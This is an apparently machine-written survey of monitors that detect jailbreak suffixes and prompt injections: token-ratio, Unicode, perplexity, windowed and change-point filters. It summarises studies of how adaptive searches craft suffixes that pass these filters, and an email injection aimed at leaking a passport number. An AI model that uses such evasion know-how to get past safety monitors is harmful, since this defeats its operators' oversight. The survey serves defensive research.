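Averaging characters per token over a whole prompt can hide a short disguised passage. If a prompt has 90 tokens of plain English at 4.8 characters each and 10 tokens of cipher at 2.1, the average is 453/100, or about 4.5, which looks normal.

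Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window. The filter computes the ratio for tokens 1 to 5, then for tokens 2 to 6, and so on to the end. Windows inside the cipher would have a ratio of about 2.1, even though the whole prompt has a ratio of 4.5. They illustrate this with one mixed text, where the ratio drops at the disguised part.

They don't report how often the window flags ordinary text, but the rate is likely much higher than the whole-prompt filter's. For example, the five tokens in "if I am on a" have 13 characters, counting the space before each word. That is 2.6 characters per token, which is below every threshold in the table. A 100-token prompt has 96 five-token windows, and a single low one is enough to flag the prompt. Longer windows would reduce false alarms, because short words tend to average out with longer ones, but they would also miss shorter disguised passages.

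Fragmentation is even harder to see in the average. If a change of spelling splits one word of a 60-token prompt into four tokens, the ratio falls from about 4.8 to 4.6. When Roberts and colleagues randomly replaced more and more of an essay's characters, the ratio fell exponentially, so the first replacements lowered it the most. A prompt should therefore stand out fairly soon as damaged words accumulate, but it will not if only a few are damaged.

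A more direct way to find broken-up words is to look for the patterns that the usual alterations leave behind. The scanner that Li and colleagues used on public safety-training data has three such rules:

- A word of at least four characters contains a digit among its letters, and digits make up at least 15% of it.
- At least four fragments of one to three letters follow one another, and at least half of them are not common short English words.
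- A word of at least five letters switches between capitals and small letters at least twice, in a way that normal capitalisation does not explain.

They tested the rules on 270 prompts they had altered themselves. The scanner detected 100% of the prompts with digits in place of letters, 99% of those with mixed capitals and 61% of those with inserted spaces. All the prompts it missed in the last group had fewer than ten inserted spaces. They report that the attacks that reliably weakened refusals used at least ten, so the 61% detection rate may be less of a problem than it seems.

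The scanner also flagged only one of 500 unaltered prompts, because of an acronym, but its false-alarm rate would probably be higher in general use. By the published definitions, "YouTube" and "JavaScript" both have too many changes of case, and "MP3s" has a digit among its letters. Such words may be rare in the two collections of safety-training data that the 500 prompts came from. Li and colleagues built the scanner to search training data and never proposed it as a live monitor. A developer who used it as one would need at least a list of exceptions.

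### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some disguises are easier to find from characters than from tokens. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters. Some control how neighbouring characters look or join, and others are left over from abandoned uses. A text can contain hundreds of them and look unchanged on screen.

These characters lower the ratio sharply. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) examined 256 of them and found that, with several tokenizers, more than 90% take four tokens each, or 0.25 characters per token. Adding 50 of them to the 613-character passage would give it 663 characters and about 328 tokens, lowering its ratio from 4.8 to 2.0. However, the GPT-2 rule would probably misclassify the result as text in another script, since the characters are outside the Latin alphabet. It makes more sense to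 check for invisible characters first, by their Unicode numbers.

Graves (2026) warns in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that removing every zero-width character would damage text in several Indian scripts, which use them to join letters, and emojis that combine several symbols into one. Graves recommends filtering for the specific patterns that hidden messages produce, but did not measure how well this works. The need for filtering depends on the system, because the five models Graves tested almost never followed a hidden instruction unless they could run code or the prompt explained how to decode it.

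Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, can also change the tokens without changing what a reader sees. A common defence is to flag words that mix scripts. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of 40 languages, explains that a mixed-script detector checks only the script that Unicode assigns to each character. It can therefore catch the Cyrillic letter, but not an extra-wide version of a Latin letter, which Unicode still counts as Latin. The study also found that substitutions in the same language can be hard to detect by one method and easy to detect by another.

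The best measurements come from research on detectors of AI-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) inserted invisible characters into human-written texts. One detector, which relies on token probabilities, then labelled 98.5% of them as AI-written. Removing the characters lowered the rate to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents exactly. The same cleaning would presumably help a monitor that uses token statistics, and it would also make the text easier for other filters to process.

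The study compared two ways of replacing look-alike letters with the ones they imitate. A table of 47 pairs chosen by the researchers reversed 61.8% of the substitutions, and Unicode's full list of similar characters reversed 98.0%. But the full list also altered 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the short table. If a monitor flagged every altered document, these would be its false-alarm rates, and both are higher than those of CPT filtering. The full list also caused four of the nine AI-text detectors to label more human writing as AI-generated. Either list seems more useful for cleaning text before passing it on than for raising an alarm.

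Character checks and CPT filtering catch different disguises, so there is a case for using both. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for AI agents that make payments caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and extra-wide letters, but missed instructions in Base64, which CPT filtering finds easily. The paper's remedy is to decode Base64 before scanning, which lets the scanner check what the text means.

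### Changes of style within a document

All these checks compare a prompt with a fixed standard for normal text. Another approach compares one part of a document with the next. This suits prompt injection because the hidden instructions and the surrounding page usually have different authors.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that moves through a document in windows of 50 tokens, 25 tokens at a time. For each window it computes nine features, including average word length, the density of punctuation, the share of capital letters and the share of words that occur only once. It then measures how much the mix of features differs between neighbouring windows. A large difference suggests that the author has changed.

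Adding this detector to a set of 26 that search for known patterns raised the F1 score from 0.889 to 1.000, with no false alarms on long harmless documents. The researchers created the test documents themselves, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They expected injected text to be full of commands and capital letters, which are what the features measure. An instruction written in the same style as the rest of the page might not produce a jump.

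Still, comparing each part of a document with the rest has an advantage over a fixed threshold. A page written entirely in Romanized Nepali has short tokens throughout, so no part of it would stand out. But a quoted contract or a block of code might, since it also changes the style abruptly.

### Why a suffix can have a normal ratio

The tests of CPT filtering included no adversarial suffixes, and no later study seems to have tested them. Success with ciphers is weak evidence that the filter would catch suffixes. A cipher turns words into strings that the tokenizer has to split into short tokens, whereas a search such as GCG builds a suffix from tokens in the vocabulary and can choose long ones.

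The suffix from the toy search, "purple seven jam", shows the difference. With a space before each word, it has 17 characters and should take three tokens. That gives a ratio of 5.7, higher than that of the plain English passage. Rearranging a sensible sentence into nonsense usually leaves the ratio unchanged.

Real suffixes are more mixed. *TRAP* (2024) used optimised suffixes harmlessly, to identify which model is behind a service by making it answer with a chosen number. The 30 examples it prints are jumbles of whole English words, pieces of words from other languages, programming terms, and runs of brackets and other symbols. The whole words would raise the number of characters per token and the symbols would lower it, so the overall ratio could easily be close to that of normal text.

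Even a suffix with unusually short tokens might not lower the prompt's average enough to be detected. If a request has 30 tokens averaging 4.8 characters and the suffix has 20 tokens averaging 2.0, the whole prompt averages 184/50 ≈ 3.7 characters per token, still well above the thresholds.

Under-trained tokens can raise the ratio, whereas a detector would look for a low one. The single token " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 18 characters, including the leading space, so adding it to a prompt raises the average.

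A sliding window might work better on suffixes like those in *TRAP*, because a run of brackets can have very few characters per token over a five-token span. But brackets also cluster in ordinary code and mathematical formulas, and nobody has measured whether a window could distinguish these from attack suffixes at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

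## Can improbable text reveal an adversarial suffix?

Even when a suffix has a normal number of characters per token, a language model usually assigns it a very low probability. In 2023, three groups of researchers built filters that flag improbable text and caught nearly every GCG suffix they tried. Their attacks were mostly gibberish added to short requests. Detection is harder when the prompt is long, because ordinary text dilutes the signal, or when the suffix reads almost like ordinary text.

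### The filters of 2023

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to make about 1,400 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a real suffix was above 200.

They also collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some of these had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. High perplexity was most common among single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because little text comes before them, and in a short prompt they make up most of the average. For example, three tokens with surprisals of 14, 10 and 9 bits average 11 bits, which is a perplexity of 2,048.

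Length helps to separate these cases, since a three-token prompt has no room for a request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers per prompt, its perplexity and its length in tokens. They scored it with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall (R) than to precision (P):

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The classifier scored 94.2% on the test prompts, while a plain threshold at a perplexity of 1,000 scored 87.2%. The classifier missed 4 of 359 GCG suffixes, but it missed all 23 human-written attack prompts because their perplexity was normal. Judging from the published scores, it wrongly flagged about one of some 26,000 ordinary prompts.

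That false-alarm rate is extremely low, but the test was easy in some respects. All the machine-made attacks came from one search method and consisted of a short request followed by a suffix of similar length, so they fell within a narrow range of lengths and perplexities that few ordinary prompts shared. Each request had about 20 suffixes, so many test prompts probably contained the same request as a training prompt. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single dataset.

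Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. When they added GCG suffixes, the filter missed at most 1% of the attacks on each of five open models. But it flagged an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna. The harmful requests are mostly short sentences in plain English, so a threshold based only on them is probably too strict for the variety of things people ask.

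The same researchers also split each prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any window's perplexity was above a limit. This version let through practically none of the attacks but flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions. They judged that rejecting about one harmless request in ten would be untenable, and suggested using a perplexity filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

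### How a long prompt hides a suffix

Averaging can hide a suffix from a perplexity filter, just as it can hide a short enciphered passage from a characters-per-token filter. Take a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, or about 13.3 bits per token, and put it after ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, or about 4.3 bits per token:

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Average surprisal | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
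|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.4 bits | about 700 |
| 80 | 6.1 bits | about 69 |
| 980 | 4.5 bits | about 23 |

All three prompts contain the same suffix. In the first, it raises the perplexity to 35 times that of ordinary text. In the last, it raises the perplexity by only 3 points, much less than the normal variation between texts. Someone who pastes a long document before a request could therefore hide a suffix from a whole-prompt filter without trying.

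The LessWrong forum post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* traces a pattern in the 2023 data to this averaging. When Alon and Kamfonas plotted the perplexity of their attack prompts against length on logarithmic axes, the points formed a nearly straight downward line. The post's author repeated the measurements with GPT-2 and found the same line.

The author then simulated prompts using only the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix. The simulated points closely overlapped the real ones. Longer requests dilute the suffix more, so the line can be explained without considering how suffixes work. However, the simulation assumes that the request has no effect on the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which can't be quite true, and the author judged the match by eye. The replication also included much longer attack prompts than the original study.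 As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with a real suffix became hard to tell apart from those with a harmless placeholder.

A classifier that accounts for prompt length can learn that a perplexity of 69 is high for a 100-token prompt. But it can't reliably flag a 1,000-token prompt with a perplexity of 23, because many harmless prompts of that length have the same perplexity.

Measuring perplexity in windows avoids the dilution, because a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 however long the prompt is. But, as with characters per token, each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one ordinary window in 1,000 exceeds the limit. A 1,000-token prompt has 100 separate ten-token windows, so if the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For a 50-token prompt, it is about 0.5%.

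An operator also has to choose a window size without knowing how long a suffix will be. If a 20-token window covers ten tokens of ordinary text and ten of the suffix, its perplexity is about 450, compared with 10,000 for a window that covers only suffix tokens.

### Labelling single tokens

In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) decide for each token whether it belongs to a suffix, so they don't need to choose a window size. They also consider neighbouring tokens, because a suffix is usually one continuous run, while a surprising word in normal text usually stands alone.

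Their method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is ordinary text, its cost is its surprisal according to a language model. If it belongs to a suffix, they treat it as a random choice from all the printable tokens in the vocabulary, so its cost is the logarithm of the number of such tokens. Every change of label from one token to the next adds a further cost, λ. The program finds the labels with the lowest total:

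total cost = sum of the token costs + λ × number of label changes

The full formula has another term that makes the suffix label more or less likely overall.

Suppose there are 1,024 printable tokens, so that each token labelled as a suffix counts as 10 bits, and let λ, the penalty for each label change, be 6 bits. A prompt has seven tokens with surprisals of 3, 14, 4, 13, 9, 14 and 12 bits. Labelling the second token as a suffix would reduce the total by 4 bits, but the label would have to change before and after it, which adds 12, so the token keeps its ordinary label. The last four tokens have a total surprisal of 48 bits and would count as 40 if labelled as a suffix. That reduces the total by 8 bits, and the single label change adds only 6, so all four get the suffix label, including the 9-bit token, which would have looked ordinary by itself.

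If λ is zero, the program labels every token separately. If λ is extremely large, all the tokens must have the same label, and the method turns into a whole-prompt perplexity filter. For values in between, the length of the suspicious stretch depends on the data. The program will also tend to miss very short suffixes, because relabeling a few surprising tokens lowers the objective by less than the penalty for changing labels raises it.

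Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 without. It classified every prompt correctly with each of eight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. In classifying individual tokens, the method achieved an F1 score between 0.94 and 0.98 with this small model and above 0.99 with the Llama 2 models.

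However, the prompts without suffixes were plain English requests from the same collection as the attacks. They didn't include the code, mathematics and foreign words that caused high scores in Alon and Kamfonas's data. Even for prompts of the same kind, no false alarms in 107 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The result shows that a monitor can locate a gibberish suffix very precisely in a short prompt, but provides little evidence about how often the monitor would flag harmless users.

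### Surprisal compared with entropy

A high surprisal is less suspicious where the entropy is also high, as it is after "My name is". To reduce false alarms, the LessWrong post therefore subtracts one from the other:

score = (surprisal − entropy) / log₂(vocabulary size)

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the divisor is about 15.6 bits. A name with a surprisal of 9 bits where the entropy is 8 bits scores 1/15.6, or 0.06. A suffix token with a surprisal of 14 bits where the entropy is 2 bits scores 12/15.6, or 0.77. Text that matches the model's probabilities should score about zero on average, whether or not it is predictable.

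In the post's examples, normal text scored around zero, and suffix tokens often scored between 0.5 and 1. The correction is sensible, but the post doesn't report how many attacks it would detect or how many ordinary prompts it would flag. The correction also wouldn't help detect a suffix whose tokens are all plausible. If a search picks one of 64 equally likely tokens at each step, the surprisal and the entropy are both 6 bits, so the score is zero.

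### Attacks that read like ordinary text

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google tested a perplexity filter on both gibberish and readable attacks. Gemini had to summarise emails containing hidden instructions that tried to make it send the user's passport number to an attacker. One automated method produced strings of random-looking tokens, and two others wrote instructions in natural language. The filter scored only the email, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the score.

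With the threshold set to flag no more than 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable attacks. Using windows of 20 tokens worked better on the gibberish attacks, catching 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% with a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures may be imprecise because the researchers probably had only a small number of attack strings, as 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16.

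The readable attacks also worked without being designed to avoid the filter. Shi and colleagues made them against Gemini 2.0 with no filter in place. When they added the filter, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An instruction in normal English is no more improbable than the other sentences in an email.

This test used planted instructions, and a suffix that overrides a refusal might be harder to write in natural language. But a perplexity filter can also miss fluent attacks on refusals. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that one such filter flagged nothing in 3,000 tests with fluently written attack prompts. Alon and Kamfonas had already found, with 23 handwritten examples, that such prompts are outside the filter's intended range.

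Some programs optimise adversarial suffixes for their effect while keeping them fairly readable. These suffixes can have normal overall perplexity, but the optimisation may still leave a trace in how the model's predictions change from one token to the next.

### Adding up small changes

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looks for traces of fluent adversarial suffixes in next-token entropy. It suggests that a search for a fluent suffix needs positions where many next tokens are plausible. An entropy of 1 bit effectively leaves two likely choices. An entropy of 6 bits leaves 64, which gives the search a better chance of finding a token that is both plausible and useful for the attack. If so, entropy should rise when the suffix begins and remain high, even if no single token is very surprising.

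Their detector first estimates the model's normal entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. It computes the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens, then the median distance from that value, and multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to get a scale comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 bits. The median is 2, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5. The median distance is 1, so the scale is about 1.48, and the unusual value of 7 hardly affects the median or the scale.

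The detector then standardises the entropy of each token in the user's message:

Z = (entropy − median) / scale

An entropy of 3.5 bits becomes 1.5/1.48, or about 1.0. Finally, the detector keeps a running sum W that can never fall below zero:

new W = max(0, old W + Z − k)

This rule dates from 1954 and is known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Statisticians use it to detect a lasting change in a series of measurements. The constant k sets how much increase to ignore at each step, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues use k = 0 for their main results. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Here is a short run:

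| Token | Z | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

At the second token, the sum would have been −0.3, so the rule sets it to zero. If h were 2.5, the alarm would come at the fifth token, and the detector would estimate that the suffix began at the third, the first token after the last reset. No single value of Z is remarkable, but three moderately high ones in a row add up. A single spike has less effect. If Z is 3 at one token and −1 at the next three, W rises to 3 and then returns to zero.

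Real thresholds are much higher. In an example for Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use h = 43.9. If W is zero when the suffix begins, a 20-token suffix needs an average Z of about 2.2 to set off the alarm, while a 44-token suffix needs an average of about 1. The detector can therefore pick up a weaker signal in a longer suffix. The detector takes little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities when it processes the prompt.

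### The test on matched prompts

The researchers collected 1,012 attack prompts from five families of search methods. GCG and its variants produced 200 of them, and four newer methods, several of which aim for readable text, produced the other 812. For comparison, the researchers chose 1,012 harmless prompts from two collections, one of questions in many languages and one of instructions. They matched the distribution of perplexities in the harmless prompts to that of three of the newer attack methods. They repeated this for six open chat models from 2023 and 2024.

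This deliberately makes whole-prompt perplexity useless for detection. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, no better than guessing. Its F1 score was 0.67, the same as a filter that flags every prompt would get when half the prompts are attacks.

The more useful comparison is with windows. The researchers tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and report the best size for each model:

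| Model | F1, best window | F1, change-point detector | AUROC, best window | AUROC, change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The detector had an F1 score at least as high as the windows on every model, even though the windows had the advantage of a size picked afterwards. The best size varied from 1 to 15 tokens, so an operator choosing in advance would probably do worse. But the detector's lead was modest. When the researchers split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, the lead was larger than the detector's typical variation between parts only on the two Llama models.

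A further experiment on Llama-2-7B separates the two new ingredients, entropy and the running sum. It compares the running sum with simply taking the highest single token:

| Signal | F1, highest single token | F1, running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.734 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.699 | 0.818 |

The running sum improved F1 by 0.12 to 0.14. Entropy was worse than surprisal in both columns, so the improvement came from adding up evidence over many tokens, not from entropy. The researchers still use entropy in the rest of the paper because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt. These results suggest that surprisal is worth trying in a monitor, although the comparison covers only one model. A running sum of the difference between surprisal and entropy, which the experiment didn't include, would also be worth testing.

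### Does the detector find the suffix or the length?

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also checked where the alarms occurred on Llama-2-7B. Of the prompts that set off the detector, 79.6% were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and 20.4% were harmless. The detector never went off before a suffix began. With windows, between 17% and 46% of alarms fell entirely inside the suffix. Many of the rest came from windows that overlapped the start of the suffix, which is a less serious error than flagging a harmless prompt.

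The location of the alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the suffix always comes last. A running sum has more time to grow by the end of a prompt, so a detector that responded only to length would also tend to go off there. The researchers matched the harmless prompts for perplexity but apparently not for length. If the attack prompts were longer, length could explain part of the detector's success, as it did for Alon and Kamfonas's classifier.

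The results for other values of k fit this suspicion. With k = −0.5, every token adds an extra 0.5 to the sum, so W tends to grow with length even in normal text. This setting raised the average F1 over the six models from 0.81 to 0.85. With k = 0.5, which suppresses this growth, the average fell to 0.774, almost the same as the 0.773 for windows.

An innocent explanation is also possible, since a fluent suffix may raise entropy only slightly, and a higher k would then remove the signal the detector needs. The researchers' plots of the running sum partly support this. The sum kept returning to zero for a typical harmless prompt, whereas for a typical attack it rose from the start of the suffix, abruptly with GCG and more gradually with the fluent methods. The suffix therefore seems to change the entropy, but a test with harmless prompts of the same length would show how much of the detector's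 advantage depends on that change.

### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

The alarm locations also allow an estimate of the false-alarm rate on Llama-2-7B. If 79.6% of the flagged prompts were attacks (the detector's precision), an F1 of 0.82 implies that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 260 would be correct. That would rule out blocking every flagged prompt, but an operator could still use the detector to choose which prompts to check further.

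Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that look improbable. They also made the test harder for perplexity filters by choosing harmless prompts with about two and three times the perplexity of the attacks. The average F1 of windowed filters fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the change-point detector's stayed at about 0.82. In a smaller test of the same kind on Llama-2-7B, the best threshold for 15-token windows flagged 99% of harmless prompts, while the change-point detector flagged 18% and caught 84% of attacks. The detector therefore seems to handle unusual but harmless text, such as questions in other languages, better than windowed filters do. However, the researchers chose a new threshold for each test, and an operator who kept the same threshold might see worse results.

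Performance also depends on the attack. In tests by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, their detector had an F1 of 0.82 on one set of attacks and 0.98 on another. A rival detector that needs training on labelled examples scored 0.78 and 0.90 on the same sets.

A deployed monitor will face search methods that didn't exist when the operator set its threshold. To simulate this, the researchers left out one family of attacks at a time, set the threshold using the other four, and tested on the one left out. The detector lost its lead, with an average F1 of 0.47 compared with 0.48 for the best windows.

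Most of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 to 0.47 comes from attacks being rarer in these tests. Each test had only 100 to 312 attacks but still 1,012 harmless prompts, and F1 falls as attacks become rarer. With 200 attacks, a detector that still caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of about 0.57. The remaining difference suggests some loss on unfamiliar attacks. The AUROC was similar for both methods, at about 0.9 in the version of the test with k = −0.5, so the scores still ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts, but a threshold based on known attacks was not well suited to the new ones.

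## Do these monitors hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the suffixes in these tests came from searches that ignored the monitor, so their improbability may be a by-product that an attacker who knows about a perplexity filter could remove by constraining the search. But if only improbable strings can override a refusal, the attacker would have to choose between being detected and failing. The evidence so far mostly points to a by-product, although removing it usually makes the attack somewhat less successful and takes some extra computation.

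### How many strings can pass?

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2²⁹⁹ strings of 20 tokens. Suppose a filter accepts only those with an average surprisal of at most 3 bits per token (a perplexity of 8). An accepted string then has a total surprisal of at most 60 bits, so the model gives it a probability of at least 1/2⁶⁰. The probabilities of these strings can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2⁶⁰ of them, or about a billion billion, can pass. The actual number is close to this maximum if the model's next-token entropy is also about 3 bits.

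The filter rejects all but a tiny fraction of strings, but that fraction can still contain far more strings than any search could try. The filter stops the attack only if practically none of the remaining strings work, or if the search can't find the ones that do. Researchers can't check every string, so they test a filter by running their best search against it. If the attack fails, the reason may be a strong filter or a weak search. Carlini and colleagues had this problem in 2023 when they tried to tell whether safety training had made models robust.

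### Two tests from 2023

Jain and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that penalized high-perplexity prompts. As they increased the term's weight, the attack soon did worse than the same requests with no suffix. At the highest weight where the attack still had any effect, its prompts nearly always passed a filter that measured perplexity over the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed one that checked ten-token windows. Shortening the suffix raised that share to only 32%.

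This surprised them, because attackers had broken similar detectors for altered images, even when the detectors' weights were secret. They attributed the difference to weak search methods for text and left open whether a better method would change the result.

Later that year, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, presented a search that aimed for readable text from the start. They set a perplexity filter to flag 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts, and tried three kinds of suffix on Vicuna-7B with requests that the searches had not used:

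| Search | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a penalty for improbable text | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

AutoDAN's suffixes had a perplexity of around 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126, so the suffixes were more predictable than what people usually type. The filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well would not help much, since well-edited prose can also score around 12.

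The penalised version of GCG did poorly in both studies, which suggests that Jain and colleagues' result was mainly due to their search method. But Vicuna is an easy target, and Zhu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By their own check, this overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

AutoDAN's suffixes also seemed to work differently from GCG's. Many set the request in a fictional scenario or gave detailed instructions about the format of the answer, as people do when they write such prompts by hand, although the search had rewarded only readability and an affirmative opening. A suffix that works through its meaning gives a safety filter meaningful text to classify, and the prompt filter built into Microsoft's Azure service did stop somewhat more of the AutoDAN prompts (21%) than the GCG prompts (10%).

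### A filter that counts token pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran a much broader test, with stronger searches and models that had more thorough safety training. Their filter does not use a neural network. They took about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code, and counted how often each token follows each other token:

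p(b after a) = count of a followed by b / count of a

If "purple" occurs 10 million times and "jam" follows it 20,000 times, "jam" has a probability of 1/500 after "purple", or a surprisal of about 9 bits. The researchers add one to the count of every pair, so a pair that never occurs gets a very small probability instead of zero. A word that never follows "purple" would have a surprisal of about 23.3 bits there.

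The filter computes the perplexity of each eight-token window in the prompt from the surprisals of its seven adjacent token pairs. It flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this limit so that 99.9% of windows from real text would pass, and about 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of ordinary instructions also passed.

The perplexity limit of 38,276 is loose, since it allows an average of 15.2 bits per pair, slightly more than the 15 bits for a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. A window can just pass with three pairs that never occur in real text and four as common as "purple jam", because its average is (3 × 23.3 + 4 × 9)/7 = 15.1 bits.

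Pair counts are a crude model of language, but the score is the same whichever model is under attack, a computer can look it up in a table, and an operator can see which pairs caused an alarm. Counting longer sequences did not separate attacks from real text any better, because many of the longer sequences in ordinary writing don't appear even in a trillion tokens.

### Ten models and five attacks

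The researchers tried five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests. They used a judge model to decide which attacks succeeded, and it had agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 answers. Two of the attacks, GCG and a method based on random search, optimise strings regardless of fluency. The other three are designed to produce fairly fluent text. (One of these is called AutoDAN but differs from Zhu and colleagues' method of the same name.) The researchers then adapted each attack to produce only prompts that pass the filter.

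| Attack | No filter | Filter, unadapted attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| Three fluent methods | 10–22% | 9–16% | 10–19% |

These are averages over the ten models. (For unadapted GCG with the filter, the paper prints an average of 0.09, but that is the sum of the ten results, which average 0.009.)

The filter stopped nearly all unadapted gibberish attacks. When adapted to evade it, GCG kept about 85% of its original success and random search kept over 90%. Both did better than the fluent methods, so making an effective attack less odd worked better than starting with a fluent one.

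When the attack had to pass the filter, the success of random search fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 98% to 95% on Vicuna-13B and from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. Random search also surrounds the request with handwritten instructions, which may account for much of its success. GCG adds only a suffix, so its fall from 28% to 24% better measures how much less effective a suffix becomes when it has to pass the filter.

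The fluent methods lost little to the filter because their suffixes were not very unusual to begin with. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used one of these methods to make text classifiers err and measured perplexity in ten-token windows before and after adding the suffix. The highest window perplexity rose in only 2 of 21 examples. In the other 19, the original text already had a window at least as improbable as any in the suffix, so no threshold on the highest window could have separated the attacked texts from the originals. But although the method was hard to detect with a perplexity filter, it was not a strong attack on refusals, succeeding only 10% of the time on average in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

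### Pairs that never occur in real text

Because the filter counts pairs, Boreiko and colleagues could also measure how much the successful attacks relied on pairs that never occur in their trillion tokens:

| Attack and model | Share of unseen pairs, before → after adapting | Attack success, before → after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, Llama-2-7B | 53.4% → 0.5% | 82% → 63% |
| Random search, Vicuna-13B | 13.7% → 0.0% | 98% → 95% |
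| Random search, Gemma-7B | 10.0% → 2.1% | 46% → 45% |
| Random search, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% → 0.9% | 97% → 96% |
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 16.4% → 0.7% | 70% → 60% |
| GCG, Llama-2-7B | 10.2% → 0.6% | 36% → 24% |
| GCG, Gemma-7B | 1.5% → 1.2% | 14% → 14% |

On Llama-2-7B, over half the token pairs in successful random-search attacks were absent from real text. The adapted search avoided nearly all of these pairs and still succeeded on 63% of requests, so the attack does not depend on unseen pairs, even on the model where they were most common.

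They seem to help on some models. Both attacks' success rates fell most on Llama-2-7B, while GCG's didn't fall at all on Gemma-7B, where it had hardly used unseen pairs. But the share of unseen pairs doesn't predict the drop very well, since random search on Vicuna-13B gave up more unseen pairs than GCG did on Llama-2-7B and its success rate fell much less. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B used few unseen pairs because Meta had trained that model to resist gibberish, but this is a guess, since Meta has not published the training data.

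The adapted strings were still far from normal text. For random search on Llama-2-7B, the median perplexity by pair counts fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit of 38,276. Llama-2-7B's own median perplexity for the strings fell from 784,487 to 56,338, still much higher than for ordinary writing. The search didn't reward making the strings any more natural once they passed. An attacker loses little by making strings just normal enough to pass a lenient filter, but these results don't show how much more normal the strings could be made.

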